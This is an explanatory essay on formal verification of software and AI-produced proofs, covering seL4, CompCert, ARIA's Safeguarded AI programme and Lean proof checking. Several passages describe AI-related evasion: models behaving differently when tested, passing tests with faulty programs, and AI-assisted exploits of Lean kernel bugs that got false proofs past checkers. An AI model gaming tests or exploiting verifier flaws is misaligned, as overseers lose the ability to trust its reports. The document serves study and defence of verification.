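# Formally Verified Software and Hardware Produced by AI: The Mathematical Assurance Toolkit and Its Limits

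## What a proof about a program or a chip says

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a written specification in every case the model allows. The system can be a program, a chip design or the controller of a physical machine. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program, the proof checker, rejects it unless every step follows from the rules of logic. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a verification researcher, traces these tools to Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn built in 1967. Two systems still in use, Rocq (until recently called Coq) and Isabelle, date from 1984 and 1986.

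For decades, few people outside research used formal verification, because a proof about a real program took experts years of work. Interest has grown now that AI agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a compiler, write both code and proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Nora Ammann argues that an agent can produce more in an hour than a human team once did in months, while the ability to check that output has lagged behind. If the agent also delivers a proof, a user might accept the program without reading it. How much the user gains depends on what the proof establishes, which is the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

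### The form of the claim

Every result of formal verification has the same form:

> Under assumptions A, model M satisfies specification S.

The model M is a mathematical description of the system. For a program, it is usually the source code together with a semantics, which is a set of rules defining how each language construct changes the machine's memory. For a chip, it is the design described as a set of registers that change at each clock tick. For a controller, the model also includes equations for the physical process being controlled.

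The specification S is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the system must or must not do. It can be one sentence ("two devices never hold the bus at the same time") or a complete description of the system that is simpler than the program.

The proof takes the assumptions A as given, for example that the compiler translates faithfully, that memory keeps the values stored in it, and that the function's caller supplies a positive number.

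The claim is that for every behaviour b of the model M, if the assumptions A(b) hold, then the specification S(b) holds. The method is strong because it covers every behaviour of M that meets the assumptions, but it covers no others. If an assumption fails in practice, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. The theorem also can't establish that M resembles the real machine, because it is only about M. The proved claim therefore holds of the real system only if the checker, the specification, the model and the assumptions are all right. People in the field call these the trusted base.

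Testing runs the real system, with its real compiler and chip, but usually only on a sample of inputs. A function of one 32-bit integer has 4,294,967,296 possible inputs, few enough to test them all. A function of two has about 1.8 × 10^19, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests per second. Testers therefore pick cases, and they can miss faults in the cases they don't pick. A proof covers every input, but only in a model of the system, so developers of verified systems still run tests. The seL4 project, whose operating-system kernel is discussed below, runs hundreds of tests on every code change. Some exercise the parts that its proofs assume are correct, and others check whether the specification describes what the developers intended.

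### A valid proof about the wrong integers

A function that returns the absolute value of an integer illustrates both parts of this. It is an early example in the beginner's guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The function takes an integer x and returns −x if x is below zero and x otherwise. The specification is that the result is never negative.

The proof has two cases. If x < 0, the result is −x, which is positive. If x ≥ 0, the result is x itself, which is not negative. These cases cover every integer, so the theorem holds, and Dafny's verifier proves it automatically.

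The integers in that theorem are the mathematical ones, which have no largest or smallest member. A 32-bit machine integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the smallest number has no positive counterpart. To negate a number, the processor flips all its bits and adds one. The smallest number is stored as a one followed by thirty-one zeros. Flipping its bits gives a zero followed by thirty-one ones, and adding one gives back the original pattern, so the absolute value of −2,147,483,648 comes out as −2,147,483,648.

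Java behaves this way. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a change request from the project that maintains the language's open-source implementation, calls the result surprising but true. Error Prone's *MathAbsoluteNegative*, a warning in a tool that looks for bugs in Java code, describes how programmers apply the function to a random integer to get a positive one and, on rare occasions, get a negative one. A million random tests would have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting the bad input, though a tester who knows to try extreme values would find it immediately.

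The proof over unbounded integers is valid, but its model is wrong for this machine. With 32-bit integers in the model, the statement becomes "for every x from −2^31 to 2^31 − 1, the result is not negative", which is false for x = −2^31, so it cannot be proved. To repair this, the programmer can add an assumption that callers never pass the smallest integer, which makes callers responsible for avoiding it. The programmer can also change the code, as OpenJDK did by adding a function that raises an error in this case, or state the exception in the specification.

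The Dafny guide points out another weakness in the example. A function that always returns zero also satisfies the specification, because it never returns a negative number. The model would be right and the proof valid, but the function would be useless. To exclude it, the programmer must add that the result equals either x or −x.

### How people and tools divide the work

In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists. Verification therefore cannot be fully automated in general, and the main techniques differ in which work they leave to people.

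In interactive proof, a person writes the argument inside a proof assistant such as Rocq, Isabelle or Lean. Leonardo de Moura began Lean, the youngest of these, at Microsoft Research in 2013 (Yao 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*). The user states a theorem and then enters tactics, which are short commands such as "split into cases" or "apply this lemma". After each tactic, the proof assistant works out what remains to be proved. It can prove some routine goals automatically, such as many facts about adding and comparing integers, but the user supplies the definitions, the intermediate lemmas and the plan of the proof. The method can handle infinite sets of states and almost any property that can be stated, but it is very labour-intensive (Heiser 2021, *Verification and seL4*, lecture slides by one of seL4's designers). Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) report in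 *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that a single lemma about programs with several concurrent threads can take an expert hours or even days.

Dafny belongs to a family of tools in which the programmer annotates the code and an automatic solver looks for the proof. Verus does this for Rust, and SPARK for a subset of Ada. The annotations include preconditions, which must hold when a function starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it returns. The tool turns the code and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to the solver. For the absolute-value function, the formulas amount to "if x < 0 then −x ≥ 0" and "if x ≥ 0 then x ≥ 0". The solver cannot follow a loop through an unknown number of passes, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop and that each pass preserves. In *Accessible Software Verification with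 Dafny*, Leino (2017) writes that the user declares the ingredients and the verifier "fills in the proof glue". When the solver fails, the programmer has to work out whether the code is wrong or the solver needs a hint, which the Dafny guide says can be difficult.

Model checking needs the least help once it is running. The tool takes a model with finitely many states and searches every state it can reach, often in compressed form. For a circuit that grants two devices access to a shared bus, it would check that no reachable combination of requests and grants gives both devices access at once. If one does, the tool prints the sequence of steps that leads there, which engineers value as much as the proof. Size limits the method. A design with 100 bits of storage has 2^100 conceivable states, about 10^30, and each further bit doubles the number. People must therefore choose a model that is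 small enough to search but detailed enough to include any fault. Chips suit the method because their storage is finite.

### seL4, an operating-system kernel

An operating-system kernel runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undo the protection of everything else. In 2009 a team in Sydney completed a proof about a small kernel, the microkernel seL4. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof had 200,000 lines in Isabelle (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009, *seL4*). That is 23 lines of proof script for each line of C, though the figure includes general libraries and proofs that the tools generated. The proof covered only 7,500 lines of the C, because the team left out the 1,200 lines that start the machine (*Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel).

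The specification S describes a kernel in about 4,900 lines. It fixes what each operation does but leaves open how. For example, its scheduler picks any program thread that is ready to run, or else an idle thread. A more detailed description below S replaces this free choice with a rule that takes threads in order of priority and in turn. The C code is at the bottom. The team proved that each layer refines the one above, meaning that the upper layer permits everything the lower layer can do. Refinement carries over from layer to layer, so the C code refines the top specification.

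The proof uses forward simulation. One defines a relation R between states of the lower layer and states of the upper, then shows that if R holds between s and σ, and the lower layer can step from s to s′, the upper layer can step from σ to some σ′ such that R holds between s′ and σ′. Repeating this argument covers runs of any length. Most of the labour went into proving invariants, which are conditions that hold at the start and that every step preserves. One kernel invariant is that every reference in use points to an object of the expected type. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80 per cent of the effort in the upper refinement step.

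It follows that the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and never enters an infinite loop, and that every call from a user program returns. The model lets user programs do anything to the memory they can reach, so the result covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. To avoid the problem in the absolute-value example, the team mostly used 32-bit machine words instead of unbounded numbers, even in the top specification. Later work proved that the specification protects data from being changed or read without authorisation and, for some processors, that the compiled binary matches the C code.

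The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, nine of them spent on reusable tools and libraries and 11 on seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, so the proof required roughly nine times as much labour as the kernel. Trustworthy Systems gives about 25 person-years for the whole project, including design and documentation, which is why sources cite both 20 and 25. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take only 6 person-years.

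Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification exposed 144 more. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that someone forgot to update. In one case, the code compared a value from the interrupt hardware with the wrong "nothing here" marker. Many of the defects could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The counts are not a fair comparison of proof with testing, because nobody had systematically tested the C code first.

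The project publishes its assumptions. The current list, in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, has seven entries.

| Assumption | What the proofs take as given |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Hardware | The processor works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions and without tampering |
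| Hardware management | The code that handles caches and address-translation buffers is correct and does not disturb the kernel's behaviour |
| Boot code | Some 1,200 lines bring the machine into a correct starting state |
| Virtual memory | The developers found all the conditions under which the kernel's own view of memory is sound; the checker does not force this list to be complete |
| Direct memory access | Devices that write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved |
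| Side channels | For the secrecy proof only: information leaks only through channels in the model, which excludes timing |

In 2009 the list of assumptions also included the compiler, which remains an assumption wherever the later proof about the binary is missing. The project treats the soundness of logic and of Isabelle separately, and advises anyone who is worried to look at the table first. It reports that no functional defects have appeared in the verified code since 2009, although some have been found in the boot code and other parts the proofs don't cover.

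### CompCert, a C compiler

A compiler turns source code into instructions for a processor, and a fault in it can introduce errors into a program that someone has proved correct. Xavier Leroy, at the French institute INRIA, led the construction of a compiler with a proof that it does not introduce such errors. His paper *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* carefully discusses what such a proof should state.

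A compiled program C should behave like its source program S. Leroy defines a program's behaviour as what an outside observer can see: its sequence of inputs and outputs, and whether it ends, runs forever or "goes wrong" (does something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array). The notation S ⇓ B means that S runs with behaviour B. Requiring S and C to have exactly the same behaviours would be too strict. The C language often lets a compiler choose the order in which it evaluates parts of an expression, so the compiled program may have fewer behaviours than the source. A compiler may also delete a division by zero whose result the program never uses, in which case the source goes wrong but the compiled program does not.

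Leroy therefore asks for less. If S cannot go wrong, every behaviour of C must be a behaviour of S. For languages in which a program's inputs fully determine what it does, this is equivalent to a statement that is easier to prove, and it is the one that CompCert satisfies:

> For all S, C and every behaviour B that is not "going wrong": if the compiler turns S into C, and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B.

Any property of visible behaviour proved of the source program, including that it never goes wrong, therefore also holds of the compiled program. The theorem guarantees nothing about a source program that reads past the end of an array. It also does not cover speed, since a behaviour does not record time; Leroy measured speed separately and found that the compiled programs ran on average 12 per cent slower than those the standard compiler GCC produced at its second optimisation level. As Leroy remarks,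 a compiler that answered every program with an error message would satisfy the theorem, so whether the compiler handles useful programs has to be tested.

CompCert works in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages, and Leroy's team proved most passes correct by simulation, much as for seL4. But to assign a program's variables to the processor's few registers, the compiler uses a heuristic that is hard to prove correct. The team left the heuristic unverified and instead proved the correctness of a small checker, which mainly confirms that no two variables in use at the same time share a register. If the check fails, compilation stops. The assignment serves as a certificate, a mathematical object that establishes a property and is easier to check than to find.

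The development took 42,000 lines of Coq and about 3 person-years. By 2011 it had reached 50,000 lines and 4 person-years (Leroy, *Verifying a compiler*). Leroy also lists what a user of the 2009 version still had to trust: the formal semantics of C and of the processor's assembly language; the unverified parser, assembler and linker; the tools that turned the Coq text into a running compiler; and Coq itself. He worries least about Coq and considers the semantics the most delicate part, because no proof can show that a formal account of C matches both the language standard and what programmers expect. The semantics made up 10 per cent of the lines, the compiler's algorithms 14 per cent, and proofs the remaining 76 per cent. Specialists wrote all the proofs, and Kan and colleagues report that a general-purpose coding agent can now write proofs of comparable difficulty.

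## The proposal to have AI agents produce verified artifacts

If AI agents can write both programs and proofs, people could refuse to use an agent's work unless it comes with a proof. The fullest plan for this is Safeguarded AI, which ARIA has run since mid-2024 and expects to end in late 2027. The programme's budget is £59 million, according to its page on ARIA's website. It originally aimed to put mathematical limits on what powerful AI systems may do, and much of its present design comes from that first version.

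### The gatekeeper of 2024

David Dalrymple, a software engineer and the programme's first director, wrote its original thesis in early 2024. He argued that developers had no good way to show that an advanced AI system is safe. They mostly relied on evaluations, in which they ask a model a finite set of questions and estimate how often it answers unsafely, and on red-teaming, in which skilled users try to provoke unsafe answers. Both methods can reveal a problem, but finding none gives little confidence that the system is safe, because users will try other prompts and build the model into larger programs that nobody tested.

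Dalrymple wanted a stronger condition to hold before anyone deploys a system:

> For every set of initial conditions C in a family I, the probability that the system's behaviour becomes unsafe when the system starts from C is at most p.

The family I contains every situation the system might plausibly face, and it can be infinite. Dalrymple's condition has to hold in each situation separately, whereas an evaluation averages over its questions. Suppose a system is safe in 999 situations out of 1,000 and always fails in the remaining one. Its average failure rate is 0.1 per cent, so it passes an evaluation with a limit of 1 per cent. It does not meet Dalrymple's condition with the same limit, because its failure rate in that one situation is 100 per cent.

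He proposed a "gatekeeper" to meet the condition. ARIA's launch announcement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), describes it as an AI that understands and reduces the risks of other AI agents, for example when they balance an electricity grid. In the thesis, it is a workflow built from copies of a frontier model (one of the most capable models available). A training process turns one copy into the system that operators would deploy, a neural network simple enough to prove things about. Other copies help scientists and engineers write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and a safety specification, and people review every change. Another copy searches for a proof that the system meets the specification, and a separate, verified program checks the proof. Operators deploy the system only if the proof passes this check.

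Dalrymple's example of a specification is, in words:

> There is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that, with the AI in control, someone comes to harm who would have escaped it if the AI had done nothing.

To apply it, one runs the model of the surroundings twice, first with the AI in control and then with a controller that does nothing. Both runs have the same chance events, such as storms and equipment failures. Harm counts against the AI only if it occurs in the first run and not in the second, so a power cut that a storm would have caused anyway does not count. A controller that never acts meets this specification, much as the function that always returns zero met the first specification of the absolute value. The workflow therefore also needs a specification of success at the task.

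### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned this approach into a general framework. Its 17 authors include Ammann and two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. As is usual in formal verification, the claim is relative to a model, but here the model includes the part of the world that the system affects.

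The proposal allows guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a proof that the system never violates the specification, whatever its input. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, the proposal allows an estimate of such a limit, provided the estimate converges as the verifier is given more computing time.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where it cannot be exact, to allow for too many effects rather than too few. This is far more demanding than anything the seL4 or CompCert proofs require, because an AI system that deals with people can affect them in ways that nobody has listed. They concede that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to define formally, although researchers have proposed definitions.

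Their case against relying on tests starts with ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months, yet users circumvented its safety precautions within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. The third example is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention. It probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. That change would also invalidate a proof whose world model assumed the drivers' old behaviour, so the example counts against narrow assumptions as much as against testing.

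Another argument for the proposal comes from the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before a better theory of civil engineering cut failures to under 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence for the value of theory, but weaker evidence that anyone can write an adequate theory of how people and institutions respond to an AI system.

### Why ARIA changed course

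Dalrymple hoped that the programme would lead to an international agreement. If companies and governments saw that AI with quantitative guarantees was profitable, they might agree to use the most powerful AI only with such guarantees. In his simplified game-theoretic model, their willingness depended on how long the restriction would last (he aimed for under 15 years) and how much they would earn in the meantime (over 5 per cent of the potential value of unconstrained AI).

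ARIA planned a competition to award £18 million to one non-profit organisation, which would develop the AI components by adapting frontier models to write world models and search for proofs. It cancelled the competition in 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published that November, Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help, and the competition would probably have ended without a winner. ARIA moved the money to the tools that such models would use. It plans to release them as open source, and Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their models on them. A model can learn to pass a set of tests with a faulty program, but a proof has to cover every case, so he expects a proof checker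 to be much harder to cheat.

Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, published the second thesis in May 2026. In it she adds that international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. ARIA gave a related reason for cancelling a second round of projects on physical systems. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. A safer alternative reduces risk only if people cannot easily get the same capabilities without the safeguards, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

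The programme now aims to strengthen the systems society depends on so that AI-assisted attacks do less damage, a goal Ammann calls societal resilience. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet. He also chose cybersecurity because information technology gives quicker feedback than physical systems, and he expected AI to change society sooner than he had once thought.

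Ammann (2026) argues in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that finding and patching faults is not enough. Models that find faults help attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to install each fix, often on old systems they cannot easily shut down. Each patch also removes only one fault, and nobody knows how many remain. A proof could instead rule out a whole class of faults before the software is in use.

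A verified firewall protects a water company whichever AI an attacker uses, so it needs no international agreement. The 2026 design offers less than the 2024 gatekeeper design, which restricted what powerful AI systems could do in the world. Its guarantees mostly cover the things those systems make, so an agent that writes a correct firewall could still do harm elsewhere.

### The planned toolkit

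Ammann divides the toolkit into four parts, beginning with a common modelling language. Real systems combine kinds of behaviour that specialists describe in separate languages. In a power grid, a switch is either open or closed, the frequency varies continuously and demand fluctuates at random. ARIA wants a common foundation for defining and combining these languages. It should allow systems with infinitely many states, and even infinitely many dimensions, as long as the set of states is σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it. The real line qualifies, since the intervals [−1, 1], [−2, 2], [−3, 3] and so on cover it.

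The language should also handle two sorts of uncertainty. Under Bayesian uncertainty, possible outcomes have probabilities, as when an operator estimates tomorrow's demand from years of records. Under Knightian uncertainty, the possible outcomes are known but have no probabilities, as with a new kind of cyberattack, so a proof has to allow for all of them. ARIA is betting on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them. It can represent circuits, program structures and many scientific models as diagrams, with general rules for joining them, so people can derive results about a large system from results about its parts. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model that Edgar Codd published in 1970, the basis of SQL databases.

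The second part is a store for programs, specifications and proofs. Today's proof tools suit people, who work with text files, whereas ARIA's store would hold structured objects that agents can query directly. Each agent would work on its own copy, try several approaches in separate branches and merge the successful ones, while the store would keep a record of the failed ones.

This structure matters when changes are merged. Suppose one agent repairs the absolute-value function by adding the assumption that callers never pass the smallest integer, while another writes a new caller that may pass any integer. The changes are on different lines, so a text-based merge accepts both and the fault returns. In Ammann's design, the merge would fail and the store would identify the violated assumption.

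The store could also refuse any change without a valid proof. Every theorem in it would then be true, provided that the checker and its axioms are sound. The store would recheck only what a change affects. It would run many checks in parallel, close to the AI models, so that agents don't have to queue for a single checker. A checker that works incrementally and in parallel may be harder to trust than a small program that checks one proof at a time. Ammann suggests verifying proof checkers themselves.

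The third part consists of ways for people to write and audit specifications. Once a checker handles the proofs, most of what people must still trust is the specifications and assumptions. ARIA wants tools that help people translate between ordinary language and formal statements, and that draw out knowledge nobody has written down. Auditing tools would look for edge cases and hidden assumptions. Other tools would compare observations of the running system with its model. The goal is for a small team to direct and audit a much larger fleet of agents.

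The fourth part deals with social and institutional questions. Someone has to decide what level of risk a specification should allow, and the people affected may disagree. A regulator who receives a proof from a manufacturer needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system actually in use. The manufacturer may want to keep the design secret, and ARIA is interested in zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Ammann also asks which institutions could hold users of the technology accountable after deployment.

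### What exists so far

Most of the toolkit is still a plan. ARIA says it is building and testing the software, and Ammann wrote in May 2026 that the tools were fully funded. ARIA lists 22 theory projects for the modelling language, of which 15 are active and seven closed. Together they are meant to produce a definition of the languages about as long as a dissertation. In early 2025, ARIA offered £14.2 million for the store and the tools for people and expected to fund three to six teams, according to *ARIA*, a notice to applicants from Innovate UK Business Connect.

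The earlier work on applications produced preparatory results. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams across the UK received funding under the original plan. Separately, ARIA highlights a project led by the start-up HASH, which interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA is letting existing projects of this kind finish.

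The newer cybersecurity work is the part most likely to show soon whether the idea is practical. ARIA has committed £22 million to eight projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann invited applicants to use any AI and tools they could get, so these teams do not have to wait for ARIA's toolkit, but their success would not by itself show that the toolkit works. A further call is open and offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, the next deadline is 31 October 2026 and applicants will hear the result on 30 November. New teams will then have about 13 months before the programme ends.

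### The argument in six premises

The case for having AI agents produce verified artifacts, whether they use ARIA's toolkit or another, depends on six premises. Each could turn out to be false, or true only of some systems.

1. AI output outruns human review. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If review cannot keep up, she expects society to suffer security incidents that it could have prevented and to forgo useful applications of AI that nobody trusts.

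2. A checker makes trust in the author unnecessary. Checking a proof is cheap and mechanical even when finding it was hard, so a careless or hostile author should not be able to get a false claim accepted. Ammann adds that how much people gain from agents still depends on how reliable and well aligned the agents are.

3. Agents can write the proofs at a useful scale and cost. The work of proof has historically grown badly with the size of the system. Agents would have to handle systems much larger than seL4, and keep the proofs up to date as the software changes, at a price that developers will pay.

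4. People can state and review what should be proved. An agent can draft a specification, but people have to confirm that it expresses what they want. They gain little if it is as hard to understand as the program, and seL4's top specification is more than half as long as its C code.

5. Models match real systems closely enough. The match need not be perfect. The differences that remain must rarely matter, or a runtime monitor, a component that watches the running system, must notice them in time for someone to react.

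6. Verified components reduce harm. ARIA (2026), in its call for cybersecurity projects, claims that proofs eliminate entire classes of exploits, and expert attackers failed to break the verified flight software of HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. For society to benefit, organisations must also choose verified components over less safe alternatives, and attackers must not find equally damaging ways around them.

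## Why the author of a proof need not be trusted

A checker makes it unnecessary to trust a proof's author only if checking a proof takes much less work than finding one and the checker cannot accept a false statement.

A result from July 2026 illustrates how much easier it can be to check a result than to find it. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches volume, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that came out of work by the AI model Claude Fable. The map took 87 years to find, but checking it is a finite calculation with polynomials. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which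 has the same date as the announcement, presents a check in Isabelle.

Long proofs are also easier to check than to find. If an author can choose among ten moves at each step, there are 10^30 possible sequences of 30 moves. The author may have to try many of them, while the checker checks only the one the author submits.

### How a kernel checks a step

In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Suppose h is a proof of "for every whole number n, if n is even then n² is even", and e is a proof of "6 is even". The expression "h 6 e" is then a proof of "6² is even". The kernel, the small program inside Lean that accepts or rejects finished proofs, checks it as follows:

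1. It looks up h and replaces n with 6, which gives "if 6 is even then 6² is even".
2. It works out that e proves "6 is even".
3. It confirms that this is the condition h requires, so the whole expression proves "6² is even".
4. If the author claimed "36 is even" instead, the kernel computes 6² and confirms that the two statements are the same.

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a technical guide, calls these operations type inference, definitional equality checking and reduction. A long proof contains a huge number of these steps, but each relies only on definitions and theorems that the kernel has already accepted.

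People and agents usually write tactics, which a much larger program, the elaborator, turns into expressions for the kernel. The elaborator is more likely than the kernel to contain bugs, but as Carneiro (2024) explains in a forum discussion, nobody has to trust it, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. For the same reason, nobody has to trust an AI model that writes the proof.

This design is based on the de Bruijn criterion, named after the creator of Automath. Under this criterion, a program small enough for a person to inspect should be able to check every proof. In Isabelle's related design, only a few trusted functions can create a theorem. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a text for students, warns that neither design is automatically sound, since a mistake in the small trusted part can undermine everything else.

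### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code*, a 1997 paper by George Necula of Carnegie Mellon University, applied the same idea to software from strangers. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the memory it has been given. The supplier sends machine code with a proof that the code obeys the policy. The recipient's own tool generates a logical formula from the code that is true only if the code is safe, and a checker confirms that the attached proof establishes that exact formula.

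Because the recipient generates the formula, the supplier cannot substitute a proof about a different program or a more convenient model. For example, a supplier of the absolute-value function could not assume unbounded integers if the recipient's tool uses 32-bit ones. If someone tampers with the code in transit, either the check fails or the altered code still satisfies the policy. The recipient needs no signature from a trusted authority, but must still trust the policy, the tool that generates the formula and the checker. In earlier experiments, Necula and Peter Lee attached proofs to small programs that filter network traffic, and checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Producing the proofs was the hard part, and an AI agent could do that work without any change to the scheme.

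### Axioms, placeholders and compiled code

Lean lets anyone declare an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. An agent that fails to prove a lemma could declare it as an axiom, and every later step would still be valid. The placeholder `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, has much the same effect. Lean prints a warning and continues as if the proof existed.

An axiom audit catches both. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, and the list includes any use of `sorry`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms. One makes statements equal if each implies the other, another allows a choice from any non-empty collection, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal. Any other entry on the list needs an explanation.

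Some proofs involve heavy computation, which the kernel can do, but slowly. Lean also offers a shortcut that compiles the computation to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer. The trusted base then includes the compiler and the fast versions of library functions, which is far more code than a person can inspect. Lean records this shortcut as an additional axiom, so the audit reveals it too.

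An audit is only as reliable as the program that runs it. Lean files can run arbitrary code while Lean compiles them. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post by two specialists, explains that a file can change what the word "theorem" does or overwrite parts of the Lean installation. Even an unmodified installation can display a false result. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows Lean 4.33.1 placing blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of a theorem whose genuine formal proof is vast. The bug was in a low-level string-slicing function, not in the kernel.

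The defence is to export the proof to a data-only file and check that file in a separate process. Lean's recommended tool for possibly dishonest proofs, `comparator`, works this way.

### Bugs in the kernel

A bug in the kernel itself is more serious. If the kernel accepts a proof of "False", which is never true, an author can prove anything, because every statement follows from "False". Carneiro (2024) writes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported such a bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. In the summer of 2026, people found several in Lean 4 with help from AI models.

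Patrick Hulin found an exploitable bug in Lean with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July, an attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel, so `comparator` was safe. A few days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that got past `comparator` as well. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians believe this, but nobody has proved it.

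*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the main passages of a postmortem in which Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains the bug. Lean users can define a type by listing the ways to build its members, and such types can be nested, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. To handle nesting, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If a parameter appeared in none of the listed constructions, the kernel left it out of the auxiliary type and never checked it. Kumar's AI-assisted proof contained an invalid expression in such a parameter. The proof sent the definition directly to the kernel because Lean's front end would have caught the error.

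Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, did check that spot. But a week-old version had an unrelated bug and accepted the invalid expression. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, and the Lean team had a fix ready an hour after the report. Lean's release notes of 28 July advise people who may face malicious proofs to update both Lean and Nanoda.

The usual argument for independent kernels, which the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* repeats, is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument when a faulty proof triggers a bug by accident, but an attacker can combine two different bugs, as in the Collatz proof. A second kernel therefore makes an attack harder, but not impossible. Some kernels also share code or design. Carneiro's checker, Lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because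 he had ported that part of the code from it.

Other proof assistants have had such bugs too. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical ones, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post on the Collatz case, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle.

### A valid proof of a different theorem

An author can also weaken a theorem until it is easy to prove, or keep its wording but change a definition it relies on. *MENTA v6* (González, 2025), posted on a Lean forum in May 2025, announced a formal proof, "verified without sorry", that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Five minutes later, another user pointed out a code comment describing its zeta function, the central object of the hypothesis, as a stub. A kernel cannot detect this, because a function's name has no bearing on whether a proof about it is valid.

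The mismatch need not be dishonest. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, many with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses them in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, he counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so. Formal proof would have helped with three other papers, which had no Lean code and had to be retracted over a sign error.

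To prevent such mismatches, someone other than the author can fix the statement in advance. `Comparator` checks the author's untrusted solution against a trusted challenge file, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. It confirms that the theorem and the definitions it depends on are the same in both, checks the axioms and passes the proof to one or more kernels. People then have to read the challenge but not the solution. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems checks submissions automatically this way.

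### 17 million lines about the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem since 1859. He had found the proof with an internal version of Claude, and he published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. A person going through the Lean at one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days just to look at every line.

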